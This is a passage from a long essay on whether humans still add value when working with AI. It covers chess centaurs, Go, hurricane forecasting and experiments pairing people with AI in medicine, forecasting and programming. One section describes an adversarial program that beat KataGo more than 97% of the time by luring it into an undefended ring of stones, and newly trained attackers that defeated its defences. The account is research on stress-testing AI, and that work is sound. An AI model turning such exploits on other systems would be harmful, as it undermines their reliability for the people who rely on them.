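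When the overlap is high enough that a naive user already has more than half of the AI's cues, a sufficiently weak AI also makes her less accurate. At an overlap of 0.6, an AI with a precision of 0.3 raises her error from 0.333 to 0.336. As AI improves in such a field, it might first make people less accurate, then make them more accurate, and finally perform better alone than with them.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it. This conclusion depends on how far the AI can improve. Suppose the overlap is 0.4 but the AI can only ever access 30 cues, because the others are things a doctor notices at the bedside. Its precision would stop at 3, where its error is 0.250 and the naive team's is 0.233. The team would stay ahead unless somebody gave the AI a new source of information, such as a camera in the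 consulting room.

People may also face competition from other machines while they still have something to add. A hospital that can afford a second opinion could get it from another machine instead of a person. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) compared these options. They had people and programs identify objects in distorted photographs, then used a statistical model to combine their answers in pairs.

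The correlation between people's confidence in their answers and the programs' confidence was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between one program and another. A person who was somewhat less accurate than a program could therefore still be a better partner for it than a second program, but only if the gap in accuracy was small. The gap could be wider if their judgements were completely uncorrelated, but it would still have a limit. Beyond that limit, a person might still improve a machine's answers, but a second machine would improve them more.

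## What chess, Go and weather forecasting show over decades

Chess is the usual example of a field in which machines passed unaided people first and human-computer teams later. Computers passed the best unaided players between 1997 and 2006. It is much harder to say when they passed the teams. Writers have suggested dates from about 2013 to 2017, but one of the top American correspondence players still denied in 2018 that it had happened.

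### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

In May 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It examined up to 200 million positions a second, a figure Kasparov recalled in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*.

A year later, Kasparov and grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, each using a computer. The format became known as Advanced Chess. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026), an unsigned history of such partnerships, gives the score as 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers, so the machines seem to have cancelled most of his advantage. But no computer played alone in León, so the match can't show whether either player and his computer were better together than the computer alone.

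Eight *freestyle* tournaments between 2005 and 2008 allowed that comparison, because entrants could use any mix of people and programs. Two amateurs won the first, and Kasparov drew his lesson about good ways of working with machines from their win. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398, ordinary club standard.

The second tournament is much less famous. According to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, an entry from the United Arab Emirates won using Hydra, a powerful multiprocessor chess machine. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* lists the winner as a computer playing alone. A strong player came second with Rybka, a program he had written.

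### Regan's 850 performances

Luck can decide who wins a tournament, so Regan, who expected people and computers to complement each other for decades, looked at the quality of the moves instead. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 update of an earlier study, compares 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments with 849 by computers alone in the same years. A performance is a set of games by one entrant with at least 100 moves in total. Half of the computer performances came from international tournaments and half from long matches that the testing project CEGT ran between programs.

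Regan used the newly released program Stockfish 4 as the judge and measured three things:

- how often the player chose the same move as Stockfish
- how much the player's moves lost on average, by Stockfish's evaluation
- the same average loss, adjusted because players make bigger errors when one side is already ahead.

Freestyle teams were far ahead on the first measure, producing 8 of the top 10 performances, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On both measures of error, they did slightly worse than the computers.

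A player can match a chess engine's moves more often than another player and still have a larger average error. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on nine moves out of ten but loses half a pawn on the tenth. Another matches it on only seven but loses just a twentieth of a pawn on each of the other three. On average, the second player loses less than a third as much per move as the first.

The computers had more time in some of these games. Their good error scores came mainly from the CEGT matches, in which each program had 120 minutes for its first 40 moves. Freestyle teams had 70 to 110 minutes for the same number of moves, depending on the tournament. Stockfish, which judged the moves, may also have underrated the best programs and teams. It rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, so a good move could count as a mistake if the player had seen further than Stockfish did. Regan compares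 the method to a net that can still measure how many particles are in the water even though most of them are smaller than its holes.

He had removed one likely bias in the teams' favour. His earlier study used Rybka 3 as the judge, and many of the teams had played with older versions of Rybka.

These results suggest that the best teams of 2005 to 2008 were about as good as the best computers, and perhaps somewhat better. They give little support to the popular claim that a person with a computer was far better than either alone. Later retellings have also misreported the teams' lead. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur*, for example, reports that the best teams chose the engine's favourite move 85% of the time, but Regan's 85 is the number of freestyle performances in the top 100.

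### When people stopped helping

The economist Tyler Cowen had used freestyle chess as a model for the future of work in his book *Average Is Over*. By November 2013 he was wondering whether the model had already expired. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he lists four ways in which a person could improve on a chess program:

- choosing which lines of play the program should examine
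- noticing where several programs disagree, and making them look harder there
- deciding when to spend more time on a move
- preparing a trap for an opponent whose program plays predictable openings.

Cowen thought that better programs would make most of these harder. Spotting disagreements between programs might last longest, but a person also has to know which program to trust, and that gets harder as the programs' characteristic weaknesses disappear.

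Whether people could improve on a computer's play also depended on the time allowed. Drawing on a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts, Cowen reported that people had long been useless in games lasting a minute or less. In games of about 90 minutes, the best human-computer teams had beaten computers in 2008 but perhaps no longer did in 2013. With a day for each move, people still helped. Chess therefore had several automation thresholds, which machines reached years apart.

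In December 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself for less than a day and then convincingly beat another program, Stockfish. *The Age of the Centaur is Over*, a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to a team of human and computer. That doesn't follow from AlphaZero's win, because Stockfish was playing without a human partner. If anything, the win proved that Stockfish still made mistakes, so there was something left for a partner to correct.

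A freestyle tournament in the same year is more relevant. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* reports that a computer playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. But this was only one event, and some entrants had better computers than others.

Programs have since taken over the job that Cowen expected to last longest. Marginal Revolution's 2024 post *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* quotes a report on a DeepMind system that combines up to ten differently trained players, starting with AlphaZero. When one approach gets stuck, the system switches to another, and it plays better than AlphaZero alone. Combining approaches still improved play, but it didn't require a person to supply one or choose between them.

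In comments reproduced in avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), the pseudonymous writer Gwern says the era of chess centaurs, or human-computer teams, lasted "barely a decade". He thinks it would have been shorter if serious research on computer chess had continued after Deep Blue. He calls it irresponsible to offer centaurs as a reason not to worry about jobs, because chess programs were obviously going to keep improving.

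### A player who can always copy the engine

Some readers of *Cyborg Periods* questioned its claim that chess had reached the AI period. One asked for clear evidence that people no longer contributed. Another used the dominance argument, that a player can always make the engine's move. Someone conceded in reply that in slow games a person with an engine can at least match the engine alone, but argued that spending more on computers could probably replace anything the person still added.

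Correspondence chess is the best place to look for a remaining human contribution. Players have days for each move, and the world championship rules allow them to use any program. In Nastasio's *Talking modern correspondence chess* (2018), Wolff Morrow, then ranked ninth in the United States, said that a player who just repeated the engine's moves could get a fairly decent rating but would never reach the top. He was still using a computer from 2008. He was certain that AlphaZero would not beat him if he could use his own engine, though he thought it might well draw.

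In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, gives an example of how people used to win. In one position, the engines of the time recommended a line that won a pawn, but the opponent could then set up a blockade and draw. Edwards found a different move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

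Neural-network engines have since made such discoveries very rare. In the championship final, Edwards tried to defeat an opponent by manoeuvring slowly behind a fixed wall of pawns. He needed 37 moves to provoke a single pawn advance. The next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw under the rules. He tried something else and drew. He finished the tournament with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins was due to an opponent's clerical error.

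A table by CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, shows that draws have become steadily more common. The last two rows come from the international federation's reports.

| World championship final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
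| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 92.6% |
| 34th | 2024– | 100% of games finished by August 2026 |

Even these figures make the recent finals look more competitive than they were. In the 32nd, one player suffered 13 of the 17 losses. In the 33rd, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025), there were 126 draws, and the only ten wins followed the sudden death of Alexander Dronov, a former champion. The ten players credited with those wins drew all their other games and shared the title. A year later, Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026) recorded that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

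The draws can't establish that people add nothing, because every player has an engine and the results only compare one team of person and engine with another. Also, once both sides play well enough to avoid losing, a better player gets the same half point as a slightly worse one.

Suppose a computer playing alone would lose one game in 200 that a good team of a person and a computer would draw. In a full-sized final, where each player has 16 games, the computer would have about a 92% chance of avoiding any such loss. The person's real contribution to the team would therefore probably not change the tournament table.

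Chess players are looking for ways to separate strong teams from weaker ones when games end in draws. In November 2025, a tournament described in Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) began testing a scoring system that may do this by giving more credit for some draws than for others. A player who is ahead in material when the game is drawn gets three points and the opponent gets one. To find out whether the people matter, somebody would also have to enter an engine without a person, with equally good hardware.

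A reader of *Cyborg Periods* proposed a simpler test, that chess will have left the centaur period when correspondence play is so dull that nobody bothers with it. By that test, chess hasn't quite left. Entries for the preliminary round of the correspondence world championship rose by about 23% in 2026, but the 34th final started with 15 players because the organisers couldn't find 17 who had qualified and were willing to play.

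### Go

Gwern thought the centaur period in Go, when a person and a program together could beat the program alone, had lasted "a year at best". In March 2016, AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol after badly misjudging a position. A champion working with the program might have noticed the error, so a team could perhaps have beaten the program at that point. By 2017, when a stronger version played the champion Ke Jie, Gwern judged that people had fallen so far behind that they would only hinder the program. He based this on the gap between people and programs, not on games between teams and programs.

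People then started beating top Go programs again. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. An American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and used it in early 2023 to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

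KataGo's developers trained it on such positions. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested three types of defence. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

The attacking program was not good at Go in general. It beat KataGo, KataGo beat ordinary amateurs who didn't know the trick, and those amateurs easily beat the attacking program, as in rock, paper, scissors. It may therefore be impossible to rank all the players by strength, even in a single game with a clear winner. A person who only watched for rings would barely help KataGo against a normal opponent but would help it a great deal against an attacker. Pelrine's wins are a poor example of unaided human ability, because a machine had found the strategy for him.

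### Weather forecasters and their guidance

Meteorologists have worked with computers since the 1950s, which makes weather forecasting one of the oldest human-computer partnerships. They call the computers' output *guidance* and have long checked whether their own forecasts improve on it. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver cited US National Weather Service figures showing that its forecasters were about 25% more accurate than the guidance for rain and snow, and about 10% more accurate for temperature. These margins had stayed roughly constant for years while the computers improved greatly.

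Weather forecasting probably provides the best long-term evidence that people with computers stay ahead of computers alone. Forecasters kept improving on the computer guidance even as the guidance got better. But the same percentage improvement amounts to less as the error shrinks. If the guidance used to miss the temperature by four degrees and now misses by two, a 10% improvement has fallen from 0.4 of a degree to 0.2.

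In 2025, forecasters at the National Hurricane Center predicted the paths of Atlantic storms more accurately than their most trusted traditional guidance did. That guidance was a blend of the best physics-based models, which simulate the atmosphere, with automatic corrections for their usual errors. But Google DeepMind's AI model was more accurate than either the forecasters or the blend at nearly every range. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry describes both results in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* quotes the center's finding that the model also beat the official forecast in the eastern Pacific at ranges of two to five days.

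In 2026, the AI hurricane model again predicted storm paths more accurately than the official forecasts, Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Up to September 6, its predictions for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were as much as 30% more accurate at five days.

The results for wind strength were closer. DeepMind's model beat the official forecast at most lead times in 2025 but only matched it in 2026, when the automatic blend did best. An AI model from the European weather centre predicted paths very well in 2025 but was practically useless for wind strength. Machines may therefore have surpassed forecasters at predicting a storm's path, but not clearly at predicting its strength.

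### What the forecasters do with the model

The forecasters at the National Hurricane Center could see the predictions of the DeepMind model that outperformed them. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in June 2025 that the center's experts were viewing live output from DeepMind's experimental models alongside physics-based models and observations. The center planned to continue this through the 2026 season, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking*. The forecasters could have copied the model's predictions and, on average, would have been more accurate if they had.

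In 2025, forecasters had a good excuse for not copying DeepMind's model. It had no record of live seasons, so they couldn't yet know it was the best, and the European AI model's failure on wind strength shows how badly a new system can go wrong. The excuse was weaker in 2026, after a season in which DeepMind's model had performed best.

Another reason is that the center wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. A model may move a storm's predicted path east in one run and back west six hours later. People deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a steadier forecast than that, so forecasters wait to see whether a change is a real trend. Lowry says the center knows that waiting makes its forecasts somewhat less accurate.

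When Hurricane Lowell sideswiped the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest average error, the usual measure of accuracy. But its early predictions jumped around, while the official forecast moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. Someone deciding when to issue a warning might reasonably have preferred the official forecast, despite its larger average error.

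It is unclear how much of the 30% gap comes from this policy, which gives forecasters a partly different job from the model's. The rest would come from forecasters giving too much weight to their other guidance or their own judgement, like the doctors who overrule a better program.

Human forecasters may also still help when a storm changes suddenly. In *rapid intensification*, a storm's winds strengthen by at least 35 miles an hour within a day, which can turn a weak storm into a major hurricane overnight. In 2025, DeepMind's system predicted this best two or three days ahead but did poorly at shorter range. Lowry expects people to keep watching for such changes, checking the data and explaining the forecast to the public.

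"The machine alone" here means that nobody adjusts the model's forecast at the end. The forecast still depends on a great deal of other work. The model starts from a snapshot of the atmosphere that the European centre's physics-based system produces, and it was trained on weather records going back to 1940.

### From games and storms to software

Software engineers were having a similar argument in February 2026. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said software engineering was in a "centaur phase", in which an engineer with an AI system may be better than either alone. He warned that the phase might be "very brief", perhaps only a few years.

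The older records show that this is possible, but not that it is likely. The period in which people improved on the machine lasted a year or less in Go, if Gwern is right, ten to twenty years in chess, and decades in hurricane forecasting. Averaging these periods would be meaningless because their length depends on how fast the machines improve and how much information people have that the machines lack.

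A commenter on Gwern's remarks objected that nobody can generalise from games, which have limited moves and complete information, to everything people do. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from chess when they liked the lesson. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't make the opposite generalisation any safer. Kasparov himself told Cowen that any game covers only "a very limited area of human intelligence".

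Hurricane forecasting is a partial counterexample to the objection. The atmosphere has no list of legal moves, and nobody can observe all of it, yet a machine overtook the experts at predicting where storms would go. But as in chess, the outcome is soon known. Everyone knows within days where the storm went, and a machine can learn from decades of such results.

Some programming is like this. When an engineer asks for a faster version of a program, tests can show whether it gives the same answers and how long it takes. Amodei's brief centaur phase is most plausible for that kind of work. If a hospital asks for a better appointment system, the staff may not agree on what "better" means until they have used it for a year, and there is no archive of past hospitals with the right answers marked. An engineer who knows the staff might keep improving on the machine's design for much longer, and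 it would be much harder to tell when her changes had stopped helping.

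## What experiments on human and AI teams have found

Experiments can show how the same experts do on the same cases with and without a machine, which chess tournaments and hurricane seasons rarely do. In the most informative experiments, researchers test people alone, the machine alone and people using the machine on the same task.

Psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas long before modern AI. Meehl, who described the man with the broken leg, reviewed about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The predictions included how students would do at college and whether parolees would reoffend. In nearly all the studies, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

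In later studies, experts saw the formula's answer before giving their own. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a study in which clinicians used test results to detect progressive brain disease. A formula was right in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians were right in 58% on their own and 75% when they could see the formula's answer. Inexperienced clinicians improved from 63% to 68%. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the formula's answer every time.

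### Two large reviews

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. To combine such different results, they used the effect size Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

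Suppose doctors' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points. If doctors with AI score 5 points more than doctors without it, *g* is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

In October 2026 the same three researchers released *AutoAnalysis*, a larger review that covers only generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures. AI agents search for new papers, read them and extract the data, and the researchers check samples of their work. Hardly any studies appear in both reviews, but the results are similar. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

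| | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team compared with the better of people or AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

On the doctors' test, the newer figures would mean that AI raised doctors' scores by about 5 points, but that the team scored 3.5 points less than the better of the doctors or the AI alone. The intervals for the two reviews overlap, so they don't clearly show that synergy has become rarer.

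There is much less evidence about synergy than about augmentation. The newer review includes 451 experiments, but only 54 of them also tested the AI alone. In the other 397, researchers could find out whether AI helped people, but not whether the AI would have done better alone. Removing eight unusual experiments shrank the loss from 0.35 to 0.20.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams. If people and an AI are equally good, one will usually score higher in a given experiment by luck, and the team then has to beat that higher score. In experiments with many participants, this probably accounts for only a small part of the loss.

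### When the AI is the stronger partner

The averages combine opposite results. In the earlier review, teams beat both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments on different tasks that used the same screen layout, the same participant pool and equally accurate AI systems.

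| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the pattern could also arise if people, like the radiologists who read knee scans, keep their own answers too often. They would then miss more correct answers as the AI gets better.

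These results are strong evidence against the dominance argument as a prediction about real teams. On average, an AI that outperformed unaided people also outperformed people who could see its answers. The experiments don't rule out a stretch like the one in the theoretical example, where the AI was better than the person but the team was better than both. The average loss of 0.54 combines cases where the AI was barely ahead with cases where it was far ahead, so it can't show how long such a stretch lasts.

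The type of work also mattered. The earlier review found a loss of 0.27 for decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, and a gain of 0.19 for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or a picture. The gain was based on only 34 results, and the true figure could be zero. A person writing a report can use the AI's routine paragraphs and write the difficult ones herself, but someone choosing between two complete diagnoses can't combine parts of each.

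In more than 95% of the systems in the earlier review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that each partner did the part it was better at. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments with some division of labour tended to have better results on both comparisons. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

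### Whether people had a chance to learn

A doctor who has used a program for years may know which of its answers to doubt. Most participants in these experiments had no chance to learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the earlier review. The typical study had one session, no practice and 30 cases, and didn't tell people whether they had been right. Only ten studies told any participants the correct answer after each case.

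The average was a gain of 0.12 with feedback and a loss of 0.17 without it, though both figures could be zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. The average was then a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Explanations may make bad advice more convincing to people who never find out that it was bad.

The gain of 0.30 comes from only 24 results and is uncertain. No study in the review randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the tasks with feedback may simply have suited teams better.

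What people learn also matters. In records of individual cases from three studies, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, if they had useful signals to learn from. This helps a team catch up with the AI. To overtake it, people would also have to learn where the AI goes wrong and get those cases right themselves. Hurricane forecasters get feedback within days but still trail the best model.

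### Conversation instead of advice

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, where people could talk to the AI instead of only seeing its recommendation. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, got 39%.

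After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the two researchers estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. They call these gains "synergy", but other researchers call a gain over people alone "augmentation". Both teams also showed synergy in the stricter sense of doing better than either partner alone. People with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and people with Llama did better than Llama alone, which scored lower than people alone.

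People also improved on questions that the model got wrong by itself, so they can't have been merely copying its answers. A wrong answer may still contain a useful method, and a person can question one step and ask the model to try again.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment with 1,621 people. Some worked alone, while others saw the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than those who worked alone. Conversation may explain why the two experiments' results differed, but they also used different questions and AI systems.

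Skill at working with AI was partly separate from skill at answering questions alone. The correlation between the two was at most about 0.64, so the people who did best alone were not always the best with AI. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had and needed did better with it, although they did no better than others alone. An employer who chose staff by testing them without AI would therefore miss some of the people who would do best with it.

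GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered 71% of these questions correctly, leaving 29% for people to help with. A model that answered 98% correctly would leave only 2%.

### Doctors with an assistant

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians working in dermatology, most with at least four years' experience after training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA and the medical sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved and one got worse.

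The counts in the study also make it possible to work out how CORA did alone on the same 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **736** | **608** |

CORA was right 644 times, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored about 5 percentage points higher by always accepting its answer. They overruled it rightly 31 times and wrongly 61 times. In another six cases, a physician who had already agreed with CORA on the right answer changed to a wrong one.

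The physicians' first answers were correct on 48 of the 92 questions that CORA got wrong. A team that always chose the right answer when either partner had it would have scored 94%, well above CORA alone. To reach that score, the physicians needed to recognise when their own answer was right and CORA's was wrong.

The cited sources often misled physicians. In 23 of the 48 cases where only the physician was right, the physician thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 15 of those 23 the physician abandoned the correct answer. Physicians did so in only two of the other 25 cases. But the sources also helped physicians accept good advice. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they didn't.

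CORA used the language model Llama-4 Scout in this experiment. When Chanda and colleagues ran it on GPT-5 instead, it scored 93.0% on 2,207 questions from the same collection. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differed, but the better model alone came close to what the physicians and the weaker model could have achieved together with perfect judgement.

A study of hundreds of professional radiologists found even less benefit. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a discussion with Alex Moehring, who co-wrote the study. The AI was better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those who could use it did about as well, on average, as those who couldn't. They gave its predictions too little weight and counted the same evidence twice, a mistake called correlation neglect. Moehring suggested letting the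 AI decide alone when it is confident and sending the harder cases to people.

Some of the most striking medical results come from studies in which physicians and AI didn't work together. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of very difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues. The result is good evidence of the system's ability, but it can't show whether a physician could have improved on the system's diagnoses.

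### Forecasters against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest between ten professional forecasters and bots that use language models. The questions cover topics such as elections, petrol prices and company sales. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals as a group beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is effectively a tie, because luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time if the two sides were equally good.

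The score for a yes-or-no question is based on the probabilities that the two sides gave to the actual outcome. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between them. A gap of 0.26 points is like the difference between giving the actual outcome a 50% chance and a 49.9% chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which is like the difference between 50% and 41%.

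By July 2026, AI models had probably also matched the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a separate test. A tie is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, but the prediction looks less likely to hold than it did when the professionals were 20 points ahead.

The Metaculus contest compares professional forecasters with bots and has no combined team. In the spring 2026 round, the organisers hid each side's forecasts from the other, but the professionals may still have used AI. In its report on the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus said that they had access to AI tools that could speed up their research, though those it asked thought that learning to work together had helped them more. The human side may therefore already have been a loose human-computer team that could consult AI but couldn't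 copy the best bots.

A combined team of professionals and bots would have a good chance in this contest. In theory, combining two opinions helps most when both are about equally accurate and their mistakes differ. Metaculus could test this by showing the bots' forecasts to half of the professionals, or by averaging the two sides' forecasts. Adding more forecasters does not always help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the team of the best ten did.

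### Programmers

Experiments on programming often measure time instead of accuracy. In early 2025 the research group METR recruited 16 experienced programmers for 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

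METR later had an AI agent attempt 18 of the tasks alone. It passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR examined was ready to use without further work. So on these tasks, the programmers alone did better than both the AI alone and the team.

That order may well have changed. According to Margondai and colleagues, the length of task that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about eightfold between early 2025 and late 2026. A more lasting lesson is that the programmers were wrong about their own speed, so asking people whether AI helps them is no substitute for an experiment.

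### What the experiments leave out

Many experiments are too small to detect a modest benefit. The trial in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) needed 35 physicians per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points. The same design would need about 560 per group to detect a difference of 4 points. A team could be slightly better than the AI alone in many hospitals without any single trial being able to show it.

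The same design would need about 560 in each group to detect a difference of 4 points. A team could therefore be slightly better than the AI in many hospitals even if no single trial could show it.

The order of the tests can also matter. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 110 cases alone and then diagnosed the same cases with AI two weeks later, so some of any improvement could come from seeing the cases a second time. Riedl and Weidmann's participants also worked alone first, but the researchers checked extra data and found that practice and tiredness didn't explain the gains.

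Short experiments can't show how people's skills change over several years. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, the rate at which they found growths without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the rate, so the doctors may not have lost any skill. If they did lose skill, the AI's lead over them would grow even if the AI never improved.

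People may also check an AI's work more carefully in an experiment than they would in a job. In the discussion reported by Wharton Human AI Research, the economist Gérard Cachon argued that as AI improves, employees have less reason to check its output, because they will rarely find a mistake. An employer would have to pay them more and more to keep checking.

Experiments may understate what teams can do, because measuring synergy requires a task that people and AI can each attempt alone. This excludes projects that neither could complete without the other. Reviews also lag behind the technology because experiments take time to run and publish. Newer models may be better at explaining their answers and easier to work with. But they are also stronger relative to their users, which in past experiments was associated with more augmentation and less synergy.

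### What an accuracy score can miss

A mathematical result from October 2026 illustrates a contribution that most of these experiments would not record. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list of numbers contains three that add to zero. Well-known methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2, and had used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

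In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) proved that the assumption was false, with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. In an October 2026 note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal model at Anthropic had produced the proof, and that she and Alman had simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a million numbers, the method would save only about 1% of the steps, even if each step took no longer than before. The result matters for what it proves, and other researchers need to understand the proof to build on it.

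An examiner who marked proofs only as right or wrong would give full marks both to the model alone and to the model working with the two theorists, and so would record no synergy. Judges who also scored clarity and the strength of the result would see an improvement, because the joint work was simpler and proved more.

Such a score still wouldn't show that the improvement required people. To find out, someone would have to give the model's original proof to a second AI system, ask it to simplify and strengthen the argument, and compare its version with the theorists'.

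## Which humans, with which tools, are the comparison

An experiment has to use particular people, such as 46 physicians or ten professional forecasters. People who say machines have surpassed humans rarely specify which humans they mean. If they could agree on a comparison, there might be a definite date when machines surpassed humans.

### Skill and cost

In some fields, such as chess, the best programs are ahead of every human, so it no longer matters which humans they are compared with. A typical tournament chess player has a rating of about 1500, the best human about 2840 and the best programs about 3700.

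In radiology, the choice of which humans to compare with a machine can change the result. In 2017 researchers compared CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, with four radiologists, and it did better than three of them. It was also better than 99% of humanity, because fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, but that comparison wouldn't matter to a hospital. If only one working radiologist had still been better than the program, it would have surpassed all working radiologists when she retired, without having improved.

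The date also depends on whether the comparison includes cost. In late 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, on which paid online workers averaged about 64%. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person could solve one for about $5.

Such gaps in cost can close within a few years. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen since 2023, one of 5- to 10-fold a year and the other of 13-fold. A price of $3,000 would fall to $5 in about four years at the slowest of these rates, and in two and a half years at the fastest.

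### How evaluators choose their humans

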